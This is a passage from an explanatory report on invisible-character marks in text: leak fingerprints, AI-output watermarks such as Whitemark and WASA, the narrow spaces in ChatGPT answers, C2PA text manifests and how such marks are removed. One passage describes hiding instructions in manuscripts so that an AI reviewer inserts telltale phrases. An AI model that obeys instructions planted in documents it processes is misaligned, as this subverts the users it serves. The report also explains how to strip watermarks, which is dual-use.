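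Short excerpts reveal less of the mark but also give readers less context. Even a seven-word quotation has six gaps between words, and if each gap carries one bit, that is enough to narrow 4,096 recipients to 64.

The last item on Aysan's list is a program that removes every character not on an approved list. Ross suggested allowing only letters, digits and common punctuation, as Thompson's code does. This is quick, but a list of basic English characters would ruin a text in Persian and damage one in French. Deleting a homoglyph leaves a word missing a letter, and deleting an unusual space runs two words together, so those marks should be canonicalized instead. The filter also misses marks made from permitted characters. It could have caught the odd apostrophes in Claude Code's prompt, but would have missed the time-zone marker if it allowed slashes.

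### The whistleblower's problem

A journalist can work on the document in private, with any software they need. Bell's paper is about the person inside the organisation, who may have only a few minutes at a monitored office computer, no permission to install programs and no idea that hidden marks exist. The whistleblower-defending problem, as Bell calls it, is to find a method that such a person can use without attracting attention and that works against any kind of fingerprint, including kinds nobody has yet described.

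Earlier researchers mostly assumed they were tracing pirates and traitors with plenty of skill and time to remove the marks. Bell argues that a whistleblower usually needs only to detect the marks, because someone with several incriminating documents can choose to leak the unmarked ones.

Bell sees almost no safe way to check a single copy for a mark. The best hope, according to Bell, is to convert the document to plain ASCII text without graphics, which may remove the mark. ASCII is a basic character set with no zero-width characters, so a true conversion would remove those, but it would leave any words changed to identify the copy.

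With two copies, the whistleblower can compare file sizes. If they are equal, the whistleblower can compress both files with the ZIP function built into Windows and macOS and compare the compressed sizes. Even a small difference in content often changes the compressed size by a byte or more. Making a ZIP file looks like normal office work, and two colleagues can do it on separate computers and share only the file sizes.

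Bell tested this on ten extracts from PDF files, each about one megabyte, by flipping randomly chosen bits. On average, flipping one bit changed the compressed size in 39% of trials, flipping 16 bits changed it in 88%, and flipping 256 bits changed it in all of them. The test was weakest on files that were already compressed. In the hardest one, flipping 16 bits changed the compressed size in only 42% of trials. The test worked best on web pages, where flipping one bit changed the size in 95% of trials and flipping two bits changed it in all of them.

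Those figures may be too optimistic for zero-width marks. In a scheme that writes 0 as a zero-width space and 1 as a non-joiner, every recipient's file has the same size before compression, and two files differ by three bits wherever their marks differ. Bell's random flips tended to create bytes that were out of place, but a zero-width mark swaps one character for another that already appears nearby, which probably affects compression less. Equal compressed sizes therefore suggest that two files are identical but don't prove it. Different sizes don't prove that the text differs either, because Bell warns that a Microsoft Word file can change size even when nobody has edited the text.

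Fingerprints can discourage disclosure even if no one ever decodes them. Bell notes that an organisation can use them secretly to punish people who speak up, or announce them to deter people from doing so. In a 2002 Ernst & Young survey that Bell cites, 39% of respondents said they would be more likely to report fraud if they could remain anonymous. This supports the concern, but the survey asked about anonymity in general and didn't measure how many people hidden marks have deterred. In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires company audit committees to provide a way for employees to report accounting concerns anonymously, but that doesn't protect someone whose supporting documents carry a fingerprint.

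d'Amore and Serpi, who design tracing systems, acknowledge this chilling effect and suggest that the way they encrypt the payload could ease it. Their assumptions show who is most exposed. The system is meant for leakers who need the published document to be credible, as WikiLeaks and newspapers do, and who therefore can't alter it much. It leaves out the disgruntled employee who only wants to do damage and doesn't care what state the text is in. A whistleblower with evidence to present is easier to trace than a saboteur.

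### What a recovered identifier proves

According to d'Amore and Serpi, the purpose of tracing is to identify the user who "downloaded and divulged" a document. A correctly decoded fingerprint, checked against an accurate distribution list, is good evidence of which account downloaded the document and can narrow thousands of suspects to one account, but it doesn't show who divulged the document.

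Between the download and the leak, the file may have passed to an assistant who manages the recipient's email, a colleague at an unlocked computer, or an intruder. Aysan's friends suspected an insider, but the culprit was an outside hacker. If that hacker had taken fingerprinted files from an employee's account, every mark would have pointed to the employee. Repeating the test with new marks would only have made the employee look guiltier, because the hacker would have kept using the same account. Someone might also have planted the mark. To connect the copy to a person, an investigator needs other evidence, such as records of who opened the file, on which device, and where it went next.

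The Claude Code markers prove even less about an individual, because they indicate only a category. A Shanghai time zone and a company gateway would fit a foreign firm's local office as well as a reseller's customer. The keyword check searched for a string anywhere in the hostname, and one keyword was "01ai", so a gateway called team01ai.example.com would have triggered the laboratory marker whoever owned it.

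## Marking AI-generated text with invisible characters

Claude Code's markers travelled from the user's computer to Anthropic. An AI provider could also mark the text it sends to users, so that anyone who later comes across an essay or article can check whether a chatbot wrote it. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, sorts text marks by whether they are added through the training data, during generation, or after the text is finished. For invisible characters, a provider's two main options are to use a filter that adds them to each finished answer before the user sees it, or to train the model to write them along with the words.

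### A filter on the finished text

*Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (Sato, Takezawa and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of filters called EasyMark. The simplest, Whitemark, replaces every ordinary space (U+0020) with a three-per-em space (U+2004). Its detector reports a mark if it finds at least one U+2004 in the text. Marking and detecting each take one line of Python. The filter needs no access to the model, and it can process an answer while the model is still writing it.

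The detector can go wrong in two ways, and Sato and colleagues define a probability for each:

δ_FP = the probability that an unmarked text already contains U+2004

δ_FN = the probability that a text has no ordinary space to replace

The detector is then right about unmarked texts with probability at least 1 − δ_FP, and about marked texts with probability at least 1 − δ_FN. The researchers found no U+2004 in a standard set of translated texts, and at least one ordinary space in each of 100 texts written by language models. In their larger experiments, the detector missed only four marked texts, each of which was one word long.

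These definitions leave out anything that happens to a text after the filter marks it. The first also depends on which texts people put through the detector. U+2004 is rare in news articles, but *Innamark* uses it as a separator, so a human-written memo that an employer fingerprinted with *Innamark* would count as AI-written. Even a genuine Whitemark does not always mean AI was involved, since Sato and colleagues suggest that a journalist could use the filter on their own articles.

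They also compared Whitemark with three early statistical watermarks. BLEU scores a machine translation by its overlap with a human one. English-to-German translations scored 36.4 both with and without Whitemark, but between 5.2 and 32.7 with the statistical methods. Perplexity measures how poorly a second language model predicts the text, so lower is better. It stayed at 1.85 with Whitemark and rose to between 1.92 and 6.25 with the others.

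Whitemark's scores were almost certain to come out as they did, because the filter changes no printable character and the scoring software treats the two kinds of space alike. The scores show that the wording is intact, but they don't show whether readers will notice a change. Rizzo and colleagues had already found that unusual spaces shift words along the line. Sato and colleagues themselves advise using such scores only as a sanity check.

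Whitemark is of little use for Chinese or Japanese, which have few spaces, so a second filter, Variantmark, attaches a variation selector to every other Chinese character. Because some ordinary texts also contain selectors, the detector looks for the alternating pattern rather than a single selector. A third filter, Printmark, marks printed text, where a reader can't look up code points. One version alternates ordinary and three-per-em spaces, so someone with a scan can look for the mark by comparing neighbouring gaps.

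### The argument that only a rewrite removes the mark

Sato and colleagues argue that Whitemark withstands editing because the detector needs only one surviving space. An article of 2,500 characters has about 375 spaces, so a user who replaces nine-tenths of it still leaves around 37. Defeating the detector would require changing every space, which the researchers say usually happens only when someone rewrites the whole text. They see no need to call a text rewritten that thoroughly AI-generated.

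The first part of this is correct, but a single command that replaces U+2004 with U+0020 changes every space without changing any words. This is the marking command with the two code points swapped, and it restores exactly what the model wrote. Sato and colleagues concede this later in the paper, calling it Whitemark's critical limitation, but they defend the method on two grounds.

A school could install the filter as a browser add-on, and once a teacher had caught one pupil, others would be afraid to take the risk. Because most people know nothing about Unicode, this might work for a while, but only until somebody tells the pupils about the spaces.

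The other is a theorem that any reliable watermark can be erased. It assumes that the detector never flags unmarked text, and that a marked text differs in meaning from its unmarked version by at most ε′ on average. If marking lowers quality by at most ε, there is an eraser that always evades the detector and leaves text at most ε + ε′ worse than the unmarked original. For example, the eraser could replace the marked text with the closest text that the unmarked model might have written. This changes the meaning by at most ε′ on average, and the detector never flags the result. In practice, the researchers suggest translating the text into French and back.

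The theorem shows that an eraser exists, but not how much work it takes to use one. Erasing Whitemark's mark takes one command and preserves every word, while erasing a statistical watermark takes a translation program or a second model and changes much of the wording. Sato and colleagues treat these as the same drawback, but the difference would matter to someone deciding whether to remove a mark. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover detectors with a small false positive rate, such as statistical ones. The researchers acknowledge that accepting some errors may allow a mark that is harder to erase.

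### A model trained to write the mark

*Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-documented attempt to train a model to write invisible marks. The system, WASA, was designed to identify whose training data lay behind a piece of AI text so that a publisher or author could receive credit, rather than to flag the text as AI-generated. It gives each data provider a mark of ten characters drawn from six invisible ones: the zero-width space, the non-joiner, the joiner, and three invisible mathematical operators (U+2062 to U+2064). This allows 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 different marks.

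The operator of the model first picks out the fifth of each provider's sentences that are most distinctive in vocabulary, and inserts the provider's mark at a random point in each. It then trains an existing model further on the marked text. Training maximises the sum of two scores:

L = L_words + L_mark

L_words measures how well the model predicts the next word, and L_mark measures how well it predicts the mark's next character from the preceding text. The model also learns a special token that signals the start of a mark. After producing that token, it chooses the next ten tokens from only the six invisible characters, then returns to writing words.

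To test this, Wang and colleagues took 50 sentences from each provider, removed the marks, and had the model continue them. They counted an answer as correct if it carried the mark of the provider whose sentence prompted it. If the model wrote no mark, they forced it to add one. The providers in the main test were fields of science, each represented by its research papers. For comparison, they also used BM25, a standard search-engine formula, to match the generated text to a provider.

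| Data providers | BM25 | WASA with GPT-2 | WASA with Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.1% | 74.8% | 77.4% |
| 25 | 46.1% | 66.5% | 72.4% |
| 50 | 26.9% | 56.4% | 63.2% |

With ten providers, random guessing would be right 10% of the time. WASA does far better than that, but its accuracy falls steadily as providers are added. The limit is how well the model can tell the sources apart, since even 50 providers use less than a millionth of the available marks. A WASA mark records the model's prediction of the source, unlike a fingerprint in a leaked memo, which records a fact the sender knew. Nearly all of the errors were valid marks belonging to the wrong provider, so a reader who decoded one would have no sign that it was wrong.

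These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023. A current model would probably do better, since Llama 2 did better than GPT-2 at every size in the table. GPT-4 also rated the text as less natural with WASA, giving it an average of 6.93, compared with 7.74 without it. The researchers think the invisible characters may be the reason.

If someone deletes the invisible characters from text marked with WASA, the operator feeds the cleaned text back into the model to regenerate the mark. In a test with GPT-2 and ten providers, the regenerated mark identified the right provider 71.6% of the time. Accuracy was 65.1% when an attacker had also inserted extra words amounting to a fifth of the sentence.

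When a model regenerates a mark, it classifies the text by its content and no longer relies on the characters in it. It would also supply a mark for a sentence written by a person, so regeneration can suggest which provider's output a text resembles but can't show that a model wrote it.

WASA also depends on an operator who wants the marks. A publisher that marks its own articles to find out whether someone else's model was trained on them doesn't have that cooperation. *LexiMark* (2025), which proposes a word-based alternative for this purpose, points out that a developer can replace look-alike characters with their standard forms, and that leaving them in may harm training.

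### Choosing between the two

A filter is the better choice for a provider that runs its own chatbot. It marks every answer that contains a space, requires no retraining, and can insert different data each time, such as an account number or a signed credential encoded in variation selectors. But the filter is separate from the model, so if the provider publishes the model's weights (its learned numbers), anyone can run the model without the filter. A mark trained into the model remains in the published weights, though whoever downloads them can remove it by further training, and the model may omit the mark or write the wrong one.

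An attacker could check all of a model's output for invisible-character marks, as Hellmeier observes, so they may not suit uses where they must go unnoticed. Some of the language models in Hellmeier's study could also extract the hidden message once Hellmeier gave them the source code of the marking method.

A third option, open to outsiders, is to instruct the model to add the mark. *SemTrace* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers hid instructions in academic manuscripts so that if a reviewer gave one to a chatbot, the resulting review would contain telltale phrases or citations. Others have tried instructing the model to insert particular Unicode characters. This requires no cooperation from the provider, but it works only if the model follows an instruction it finds in a document, and AI companies try to prevent that because attackers use the same technique.

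### The narrow spaces in ChatGPT's answers

In April 2025, Rumi Technologies, an education-technology company, found narrow no-break spaces (U+202F) in text from o3 and o4-mini, two models that OpenAI had released that month. The characters appeared mainly in longer answers, such as essays. According to Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks*, Rumi considered their placement systematic and called them a watermark. OpenAI told Rumi that they were not a watermark but "a quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning".

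Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which the model produces many answers and a scoring process rewards the better ones. If the rewarded answers contain narrow spaces, the model may learn to use them even though nobody was scoring the spaces. This explanation is plausible, but it needs independent evidence because it comes from the company under suspicion.

Some of that support came from Hacker News readers. In the discussion *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text* (2025), they noticed that the spaces in Rumi's examples were where a careful typesetter might put them, in "FY 2025", "$8.7 billion" and "Title I". A no-break space keeps a number on the same line as its unit. Few people type one, but it is correct typography, and French uses such spaces routinely. One commenter removed the characters by asking ChatGPT to do it in a single sentence that named the code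 point, so a pupil would need to know little about Unicode to do the same.

The spaces came back with GPT-5, released that August. Patrik reported them in headings, table headers and sometimes ordinary prose in a post on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT-5 (non-reasoning) outputs U+202F*. On Patrik's Mac they appeared about a fifth as wide as a normal space, which made the text hard to read. A provider trying to hide a mark would be unlikely to choose a space that readers notice. Patrik also noted that U+202F is a single token in OpenAI's vocabulary, so a model can pick it the same way it picks a word.

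### Telling a mark from a habit

Rumi was right that the placement was systematic, but a typographic habit would also produce systematic placement. Suppose an essay has 200 spaces, a typesetter would make 12 of them non-breaking, and all six narrow spaces in the essay fall among those 12. Random placement would produce this about once in 89 million essays. That rules out a mark scattered at random, but a provider could still confine its mark to the 12 suitable gaps and encode a bit in each by using either a narrow space or an ordinary one.

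To check for a message hidden in the choice of space, an investigator would collect many answers from the model and test whether the nearby words predict which space appears. If the model writes "FY 2025" with a narrow space nearly every time, that space can carry almost no information. If the choice varies for no visible reason, but follows a rule that also works on new answers or decodes to a number with a valid checksum, someone probably designed the pattern.

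A mark that is missing from most AI answers is a poor way to identify AI text. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused*, counted unusual characters in Kazakh passages written by people and by several models. The narrow no-break space appeared in none of the human passages and in 7.8% of the outputs of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, so a detector that looked only for this character would have missed more than nine-tenths of that model's outputs. The non-breaking hyphen (U+2011), which nobody had been calling a watermark, appeared in 41.7% of the same outputs.

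The characters in Ozaman's result almost certainly came from the model itself, because another company, Groq, was running it and no filter on OpenAI's servers could have added them. Users' success in getting rid of the characters suggests the same for ChatGPT, since a filter applied after the model had finished would have put them back. On the forum, one user reported working around the GPT-5 problem by telling the model not to use U+202F.

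Comparisons between human and machine text need care because software can change characters before the text is analyzed. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) examined how well databases of biomedical abstracts preserve characters. The em dash survived in 96.4% of the eligible abstracts supplied by Crossref, but in only 1.0% of those from PubMed. Someone who treated em dashes as a sign of language model use would therefore find almost no sign of it in PubMed. Likewise, a character missing from human text may have been there until a program replaced it.

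None of these tests can rule out the simplest kind of deliberate mark, in which OpenAI purposely trained its models to put narrow spaces in typographically correct places. The text would look the same if the models had learned this by accident. Only evidence from inside the company could show which happened, such as training instructions, a detector built to look for the spaces, or testimony from someone who worked on it. Without such evidence, an accidental habit is the better explanation, because it accounts for the placement, the patchy coverage and the ugly rendering. A watermark would have to be badly designed to produce all three.

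### Later claims

Some people still suspect that AI companies mark text with invisible characters. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, the software engineer Goedecke (2026) is "pretty sure" that OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes use Unicode tricks. Goedecke has noticed that the code editor VSCode sometimes flags the spaces in text pasted from ChatGPT as unusual characters, and also cites the markers in Claude Code. Goedecke is "not sure" whether the companies use such characters to watermark AI text, and the evidence does not settle the question.

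VSCode's warning shows that an unusual character is present, but not who put it there or why. Goedecke suggests that a provider might change every third space, which would be easy to check for, but doesn't report finding that pattern or any other. The Claude Code markers were certainly deliberate, and they show that a provider was willing to hide a signal in punctuation. But they went into requests to the model, so they don't show that the provider also hid a signal in the model's answers.

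Since then, both companies have announced text watermarks of another kind. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) states that its watermark adds no hidden characters. *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI announced an invisible watermark for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, starting in the EU. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) gives its name as textGrain.

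OpenAI's mark seems to lie in the choice of words, since replacing a quarter of them defeats the detector most of the time, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). After the same edit, a long article marked by Whitemark would still contain hundreds of unusual spaces, and Whitemark's detector needs only one.

An announced watermark doesn't rule out a second, secret one. But a secret mark made of invisible characters would be hard to hide for long, since anyone can paste an answer into a program that lists its code points.

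## Carrying a signed credential inside plain text

A signed credential's value lies in its signature, so it doesn't depend on secrecy. Invisible characters can carry a long record inside a paragraph without cluttering it. The industry coalition C2PA published a way to do this in December 2025. Within weeks, people who work on the Unicode standard objected to it.

### What a manifest contains

According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a manifest starts with a set of statements about the content, such as which device captured a photo or what an editor changed. Software gathers these statements into a claim, which the signer signs. One statement must tie the manifest to its content by giving the content's hash. C2PA calls this a hard binding. Its implementation guidance recommends SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash.

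The manifest must also record how the content began. In the guidance's example, the manifest for an AI-generated video records its creation and gives its source type as "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". A chatbot's provider could label an essay the same way.

Most file formats have somewhere to put the manifest. A JPEG image has segments that viewers skip, and a Word document is a ZIP archive, so the manifest can go in as one more file. A plain text file has no such place, and a paragraph copied out of it is no longer in a file at all. C2PA's guidance lists text as a format that doesn't support embedding and suggests keeping the manifest in a separate database, called a manifest repository. Version 2.3 of the specification added a method for putting the manifest in the text itself.

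### One selector for each byte

C2PA assigns one variation selector to each byte value, since there are 256 of both. For values from 0 to 15, the program adds the value to U+FE00. For values from 16 to 255, it subtracts 16 and adds the result to U+E0100. For example, the letter C has the value 67. Subtracting 16 leaves 51, which is 33 in hexadecimal, so C becomes U+E0133.

The program encodes a short header the same way and puts it before the manifest. C2PA calls the header and manifest together a wrapper.

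| Part of the wrapper | Length in bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 8 | The letters C2PATXT and a zero |
| Version | 1 | The number 1 |
| Length | 4 | The number of bytes in the manifest |
| Manifest | As given by the length | The signed record |

The wrapper must form one unbroken block, preferably at the end of the text, with a single U+FEFF in front of it. To find it, a validator scans for U+FEFF and checks whether variation selectors follow. It decodes the first eight, and if the result matches the identifier, it reads the length and extracts the manifest. It ignores a stray byte order mark because no selectors follow it.

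C2PA says it includes the U+FEFF for compatibility with future versions of Unicode. Without it, the first selector would directly follow the last visible character, and a later version might give that pair a meaning.

### How much the wrapper adds

If a provider attaches a 3,000-byte manifest to a 500-character English paragraph, the wrapper adds 3,014 invisible characters: 3,000 selectors for the manifest, 13 for the header and one U+FEFF.

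In UTF-8, the first 16 selectors take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. If all byte values are equally common in the manifest, selectors average about 3.94 bytes each, and the wrapper takes up roughly 11,860 bytes. The paragraph grows from 500 bytes to about 12,360, nearly 25 times its original size, and six out of seven of its characters are invisible.

Other character marks would carry the same manifest less efficiently. An alphabet of four zero-width characters would need 12,000 characters, or 36,000 bytes. The method in *Innamark* would need the text of 33 average Wikipedia articles to hold it.

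Twelve kilobytes take up little disk space, but the character count can exceed a web form's limit. If a form counts code points and cuts entries off at 2,000, this paragraph arrives with about half its manifest. A validator would then report a corrupted wrapper, even though the visible text is complete.

### What the hash covers

The hash can't cover the wrapper that contains it, because writing the hash into the manifest would change the text and make the hash wrong. The manifest therefore records which bytes to leave out, and the signer's software hashes only the rest. A validator leaves out the same bytes, recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

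Before hashing, the signer and the verifier both convert the text to a standard form called NFC, so the two ways of encoding "é" produce the same hash. Without this step, copying text between programs could change the hash, because a program might switch from one encoding to the other.

In version 2.3, C2PA counts the positions of the bytes to leave out in the converted text. *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a programming library that implements version 2.4, describes counting them in the text as stored. An "é" stored with a separate accent takes three bytes, but only two after conversion, so ten of them put the two counts ten bytes apart. A validator written for one version could then reject a genuine text signed under the other.

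### What the signature adds

Suppose a company signs a notice that a meeting starts at nine, and someone changes "nine" to "ten". The hash of the altered notice no longer matches the one in the manifest. That person can calculate the new hash and write it into the manifest, but the signature covers the old one, so the signature check fails instead. Creating a new signature in the company's name requires the company's private key. Moving the wrapper to a different text doesn't work either, because that text has a different hash.

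Anyone can run Whitemark's filter on a human-written essay and mark it as AI output. To give the essay a validly signed manifest, a forger would have to steal the provider's key or trick the provider into signing the essay.

A forger can still produce a mathematically correct signature with another key, so a validator also has to check whose key it was. C2PA maintains a list of authorities that certify signers' identities.

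The signature gives less protection if an employer uses manifests as fingerprints, with a different recipient's number in each. All the copies have the same wording and therefore the same hash, so a recipient could replace their own wrapper with a colleague's and pass every check.

Harmless changes also break a hash binding. If a program turns straight quotation marks into curly ones, the check fails just as it would if someone changed the time of a meeting. A failed check shows that the text differs from the signed version, but not who changed it or whether the change matters.

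This strictness fits poorly with the method's purpose, which C2PA describes as keeping credentials with text that people copy and paste between systems. Copying a complete text into an empty document works. Copying only the opening paragraph loses the wrapper, which is at the end of the original. Copying only the last paragraph can include the wrapper, but the check fails because the hash covers the whole text. The check also fails if someone pastes the complete text under a greeting such as "Dear colleagues", unless somebody separates the two first. C2PA has a failure code for multiple wrappers, which can occur when a document contains two signed passages, although it also tells validators to use the recorded positions to pick the right one.

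Compared with the repeated code of Rizzo and colleagues, a manifest proves much more about a complete text and usually nothing about an excerpt.

### When the manifest is missing

Anyone can remove the manifest by deleting the selectors and the U+FEFF with one search-and-replace command. The visible text stays the same, and a reader can't distinguish it from text that a person typed or that came from an AI provider that doesn't sign its output. Because signing is voluntary, most honest texts have no manifest either, so a missing manifest is not evidence of anything.

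C2PA acknowledges in its guidance that platforms routinely remove manifests from images and other files. Its remedy is a soft binding, which is either an identifier calculated from the content or a watermark hidden in it. Someone who finds content without a manifest can use the soft binding to look for a copy in a repository. (C2PA calls the calculated kind a "fingerprint", though it has nothing to do with telling recipients apart.)

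This works only if the signer deposited the manifest and the soft binding survived. For text, a second mark made of invisible characters would be a poor choice, because the command that deleted the manifest could delete the mark too.

An attacker can also replace a manifest. In an example from the guidance, Mallory takes Alice's old video of civil unrest, removes her manifest, and signs the video himself to pass it off as recent. Bob, a news producer, searches a repository, finds Alice's manifest with its earlier timestamp, and decides not to trust Mallory's version. A student with a signing certificate could do the same to an AI-written essay by deleting the provider's manifest and attaching one that claims authorship. The new hash and signature would both be valid, so without a deposited copy of the original manifest, a teacher checking the essay would have no reason to doubt the student's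 claim.

### A method of last resort

Version 2.4 of the specification defines two other ways to attach a manifest to text. Encypher, a company that says it wrote C2PA's text specification, implements all three in its software library.

| Method | Where the manifest goes | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | In the page's header, as data or a link | Web pages |
| Structured text | In a comment or an opening block of settings, as data or a link | Source code, configuration files |
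| Unstructured text | In invisible variation selectors | Plain text that people will copy and paste |

*Crate c2pa_structured_text* shows that the structured method marks the start and end of the manifest with lines of capital letters and hyphens. A programmer who opens the file will notice the block and can leave it alone.

According to *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification recommends the invisible method only where no other is feasible. Encypher instead tells developers that any UTF-8 text may use any of the three methods. The company sells signing and tracking services for embedded content, so it benefits if the invisible method spreads. But a reader who copies a paragraph from a web page doesn't copy the page's header, a problem that neither of the other two methods solves.

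### The dispute over conformance

The Unicode Technical Committee had already considered a related idea in 2025. Document L2/25-241 proposed two new control characters that would let plain text declare that AI was involved. The committee broadly agreed with its script experts, who regarded such declarations as markup that belongs in a layer above the text. The experts also warned that control characters can interfere with searching and with the way software joins letters, and noted that Unicode had deprecated or abandoned similar attempts, including a set of invisible tags for naming the language of a passage. The committee asked for a public explanation of the problems with putting metadata in invisible control characters.

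C2PA's designers chose variation selectors because they are invisible and already valid, so the method needs no new characters. The Unicode Consortium advises software that doesn't support a selector to ignore it, including when searching and sorting. A wrapper at the end of a text should therefore do little harm in a program that follows this advice.

*Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a background paper registered as L2/26-042, brought the method to the committee's attention in January 2026. It argues that C2PA uses valid characters in a non-conformant way. Unicode gives meaning only to listed pairs of a character and a selector, but a wrapper is a run of thousands of selectors to which C2PA has assigned its own meanings.

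Constable and Hadley acknowledged weak points in their case. The chapter on variation selectors didn't explicitly mention conformance, and the committee's warning about searching and letter joining hardly applied to a block at the end of the text. They also suspected that the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI output, had made the work urgent.

The committee discussed the paper at length that month. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) list fragility, security and conformance as the issues, and record the view that text with embedded metadata is inherently structured data. The committee recommended a formal liaison with C2PA and assigned someone to clarify which uses of the selectors don't conform. A C2PA representative attended and maintained that the method conformed, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188*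 (2026).

Because of that disagreement, the committee agreed in July to add notes to version 18.0 stating that software does not conform if it interprets misplaced selectors, or unlisted combinations, in any way the standard doesn't authorize. A C2PA validator does this when it reads selectors as bytes. C2PA's interpretation of the standard was defensible while the wording was vague, but it is hard to reconcile with the new notes.

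The recommendation to make misplaced selectors visible is the greater threat to the method, since the Unicode Consortium can't stop anyone from running a validator. Under the definition that Freytag and colleagues proposed in March, a selector is misplaced unless it directly follows a visible character or a space. In a wrapper, the first selector follows U+FEFF and every other one follows another selector, so all of them are misplaced. Software that applied this definition and displayed each misplaced selector as a missing character would show 3,013 symbols after the 500-character paragraph.

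Constable told the July meeting that developers may also remove the characters because of the security risk they pose to language models. Another participant reported that some users of C2PA's specifications wanted to watermark plain text even where EU law didn't require it, so demand for some method will probably continue.

C2PA kept the invisible method in version 2.4 but advised using it only as a last resort. This advice is consistent with the Unicode objections, though C2PA may have had other reasons for it.

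*A Conformant Mechanism for Content Binding in Text Streams* (Condrey, 2026) proposed a compromise in April. Ordinary ASCII characters would mark where the text ends and the metadata begins, without new code points or changes to how Unicode software processes text. Condrey published the proposal as an Internet-Draft, which is a working document with no official standing, and submitted a companion proposal to the Unicode committee. The draft was due to expire in October. The ASCII markers would settle the argument about conformance, but readers would see them in every signed message, and many would probably leave them out when copying the text.

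## How character marks are stripped or lost

A character mark survives only if every program that handles the text preserves the text's exact code points. Even when no one is looking for the mark, it can disappear because an email program cleans up the spaces or someone retypes a paragraph.

### Copying between programs

*Innamark* tested how well ten marking methods, including its own, survive copying and pasting. Each test involved hiding a message in a dummy text, pasting the text into another program, copying it back out and trying to read the message. The table counts the methods whose message came back complete.

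| Where the text went | Zero-width characters (3 methods) | Spaces, tabs or line breaks (4 methods) | Homoglyphs, some with spaces (3 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text file | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Word document | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| PDF | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Email | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Microsoft Teams | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| WhatsApp | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Facebook Messenger | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| X | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The table leaves out four partial successes. Changing the font, size or colour harmed none of the messages, since formatting doesn't alter code points.

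The zero-width methods survived in some programs but not others. StegCloak, which puts its characters after a space inside the text, survived email and X but not Teams. AITSteg and CovertSYS, which put theirs at the beginning and the end, survived Teams but not email or X. Position clearly matters in some programs. Messaging apps often trim blank characters from the end of a message, and the developers blame this for the failures of CovertSYS and of SNOW, which hides its message in trailing spaces and tabs.

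Whether a mark made of unusual spaces survives depends heavily on which spaces it uses. *Innamark* tested all 17 of Unicode's visible spaces before settling on an alphabet. It left out the four-per-em space (U+2005), which Word documents, PDFs and emails did not preserve, and uses the medium mathematical space (U+205F) for the value 3 instead. Rizzo and colleagues' method, which uses U+2005, failed in both Word and email. *Innamark* worked everywhere, although in PDFs it depended on the viewer. This result is less impressive because the developers had chosen *Innamark*'s spaces by testing them in most of the same programs.

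Nemecek and colleagues assumed that copying and pasting deletes every zero-width character, which they call the pessimistic case. The WhatsApp results show that this isn't always true. When it is, the loss affects some languages more than others. A detector with the key and the original text needs about two characters of English or Persian to find a mark, but 93 of Lao, because few Lao letters have look-alikes that can carry the mark instead.

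Editing can also destroy the marks. *Innamark* tested this by replacing a random block of each of a million Wikipedia articles with a single letter. When the block covered half the article, a four-letter message survived in 75% of the articles marked with *Innamark* and 48% of those marked with StegCloak. StegCloak writes its message only once, so a block half the length of the text hits it about half the time. With a 455-character message, the survival rate fell to 8% for StegCloak and zero for *Innamark*.

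### Websites, PDFs and training data

In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) tested individual characters instead of whole methods. They wanted to help authors show that someone had trained a model on their documents, which requires a mark that stays in the text from web page to training set. They started with 235 control and formatting characters and kept the 130 that were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file.

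Researchers posted 130 characters on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub, and could copy all of them back from each site. In the pages' source code, Reddit had replaced all 130 with escape codes, which spell out a code point in ordinary characters, and LinkedIn had replaced 105. A decoder that can read the escape codes can still recover the mark.

PDFs did much worse. In a PDF set in DejaVu Sans, only 20 of the 130 characters came through, and in Helvetica only two. The number recovered also depended on the software used to copy the text. Copying from the DejaVu Sans file recovered 20 characters in Gmail's viewer, 19 in Chrome, six in Acrobat Reader and none in Firefox. An employer who fingerprints PDFs therefore can't know in advance whether a leaked paragraph will still carry its mark.

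Li and colleagues also rebuilt six published pipelines that clean text for AI training. Five removed none of the characters, and the sixth, used for a collection called the Pile, removed seven. Other projects are stricter. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a pipeline for scanned books that applies conservative cleaning to everything it publishes. It deletes the zero-width space, which the paper calls common practice, but keeps visible details such as curly quotation marks. It would therefore remove a mark made of zero-width spaces but preserve one made of curly and straight quotes.

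### Paper, screenshots and retyping

Retyping defeated all ten methods in the *Innamark* test. A printed page or a screenshot contains no code points, so text-recognition software has to infer them from the shapes. It has no basis for inserting a zero-width character, which is invisible in the image, and it will normally read a Cyrillic "а" in an English word as a Latin "a". Unusual spaces are a partial exception because their widths differ slightly. *Innamark* suggests that well-configured software could tell them apart in a scan, depending on the font and the scan quality, but does not test this.

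Text recognition software can also add invisible characters. *Institutional Books* deletes zero-width spaces partly because the software sometimes inserts them inconsistently. If an investigator finds a few in a scanned text, the software may have put them there.

### Rewriting and translation

Li and colleagues also altered 2,000 marked documents in seven ways. They compared their invisible marks, which repeat about every 32 words, with an earlier method based on homoglyphs. The figures are the average share of marks that remained detectable.

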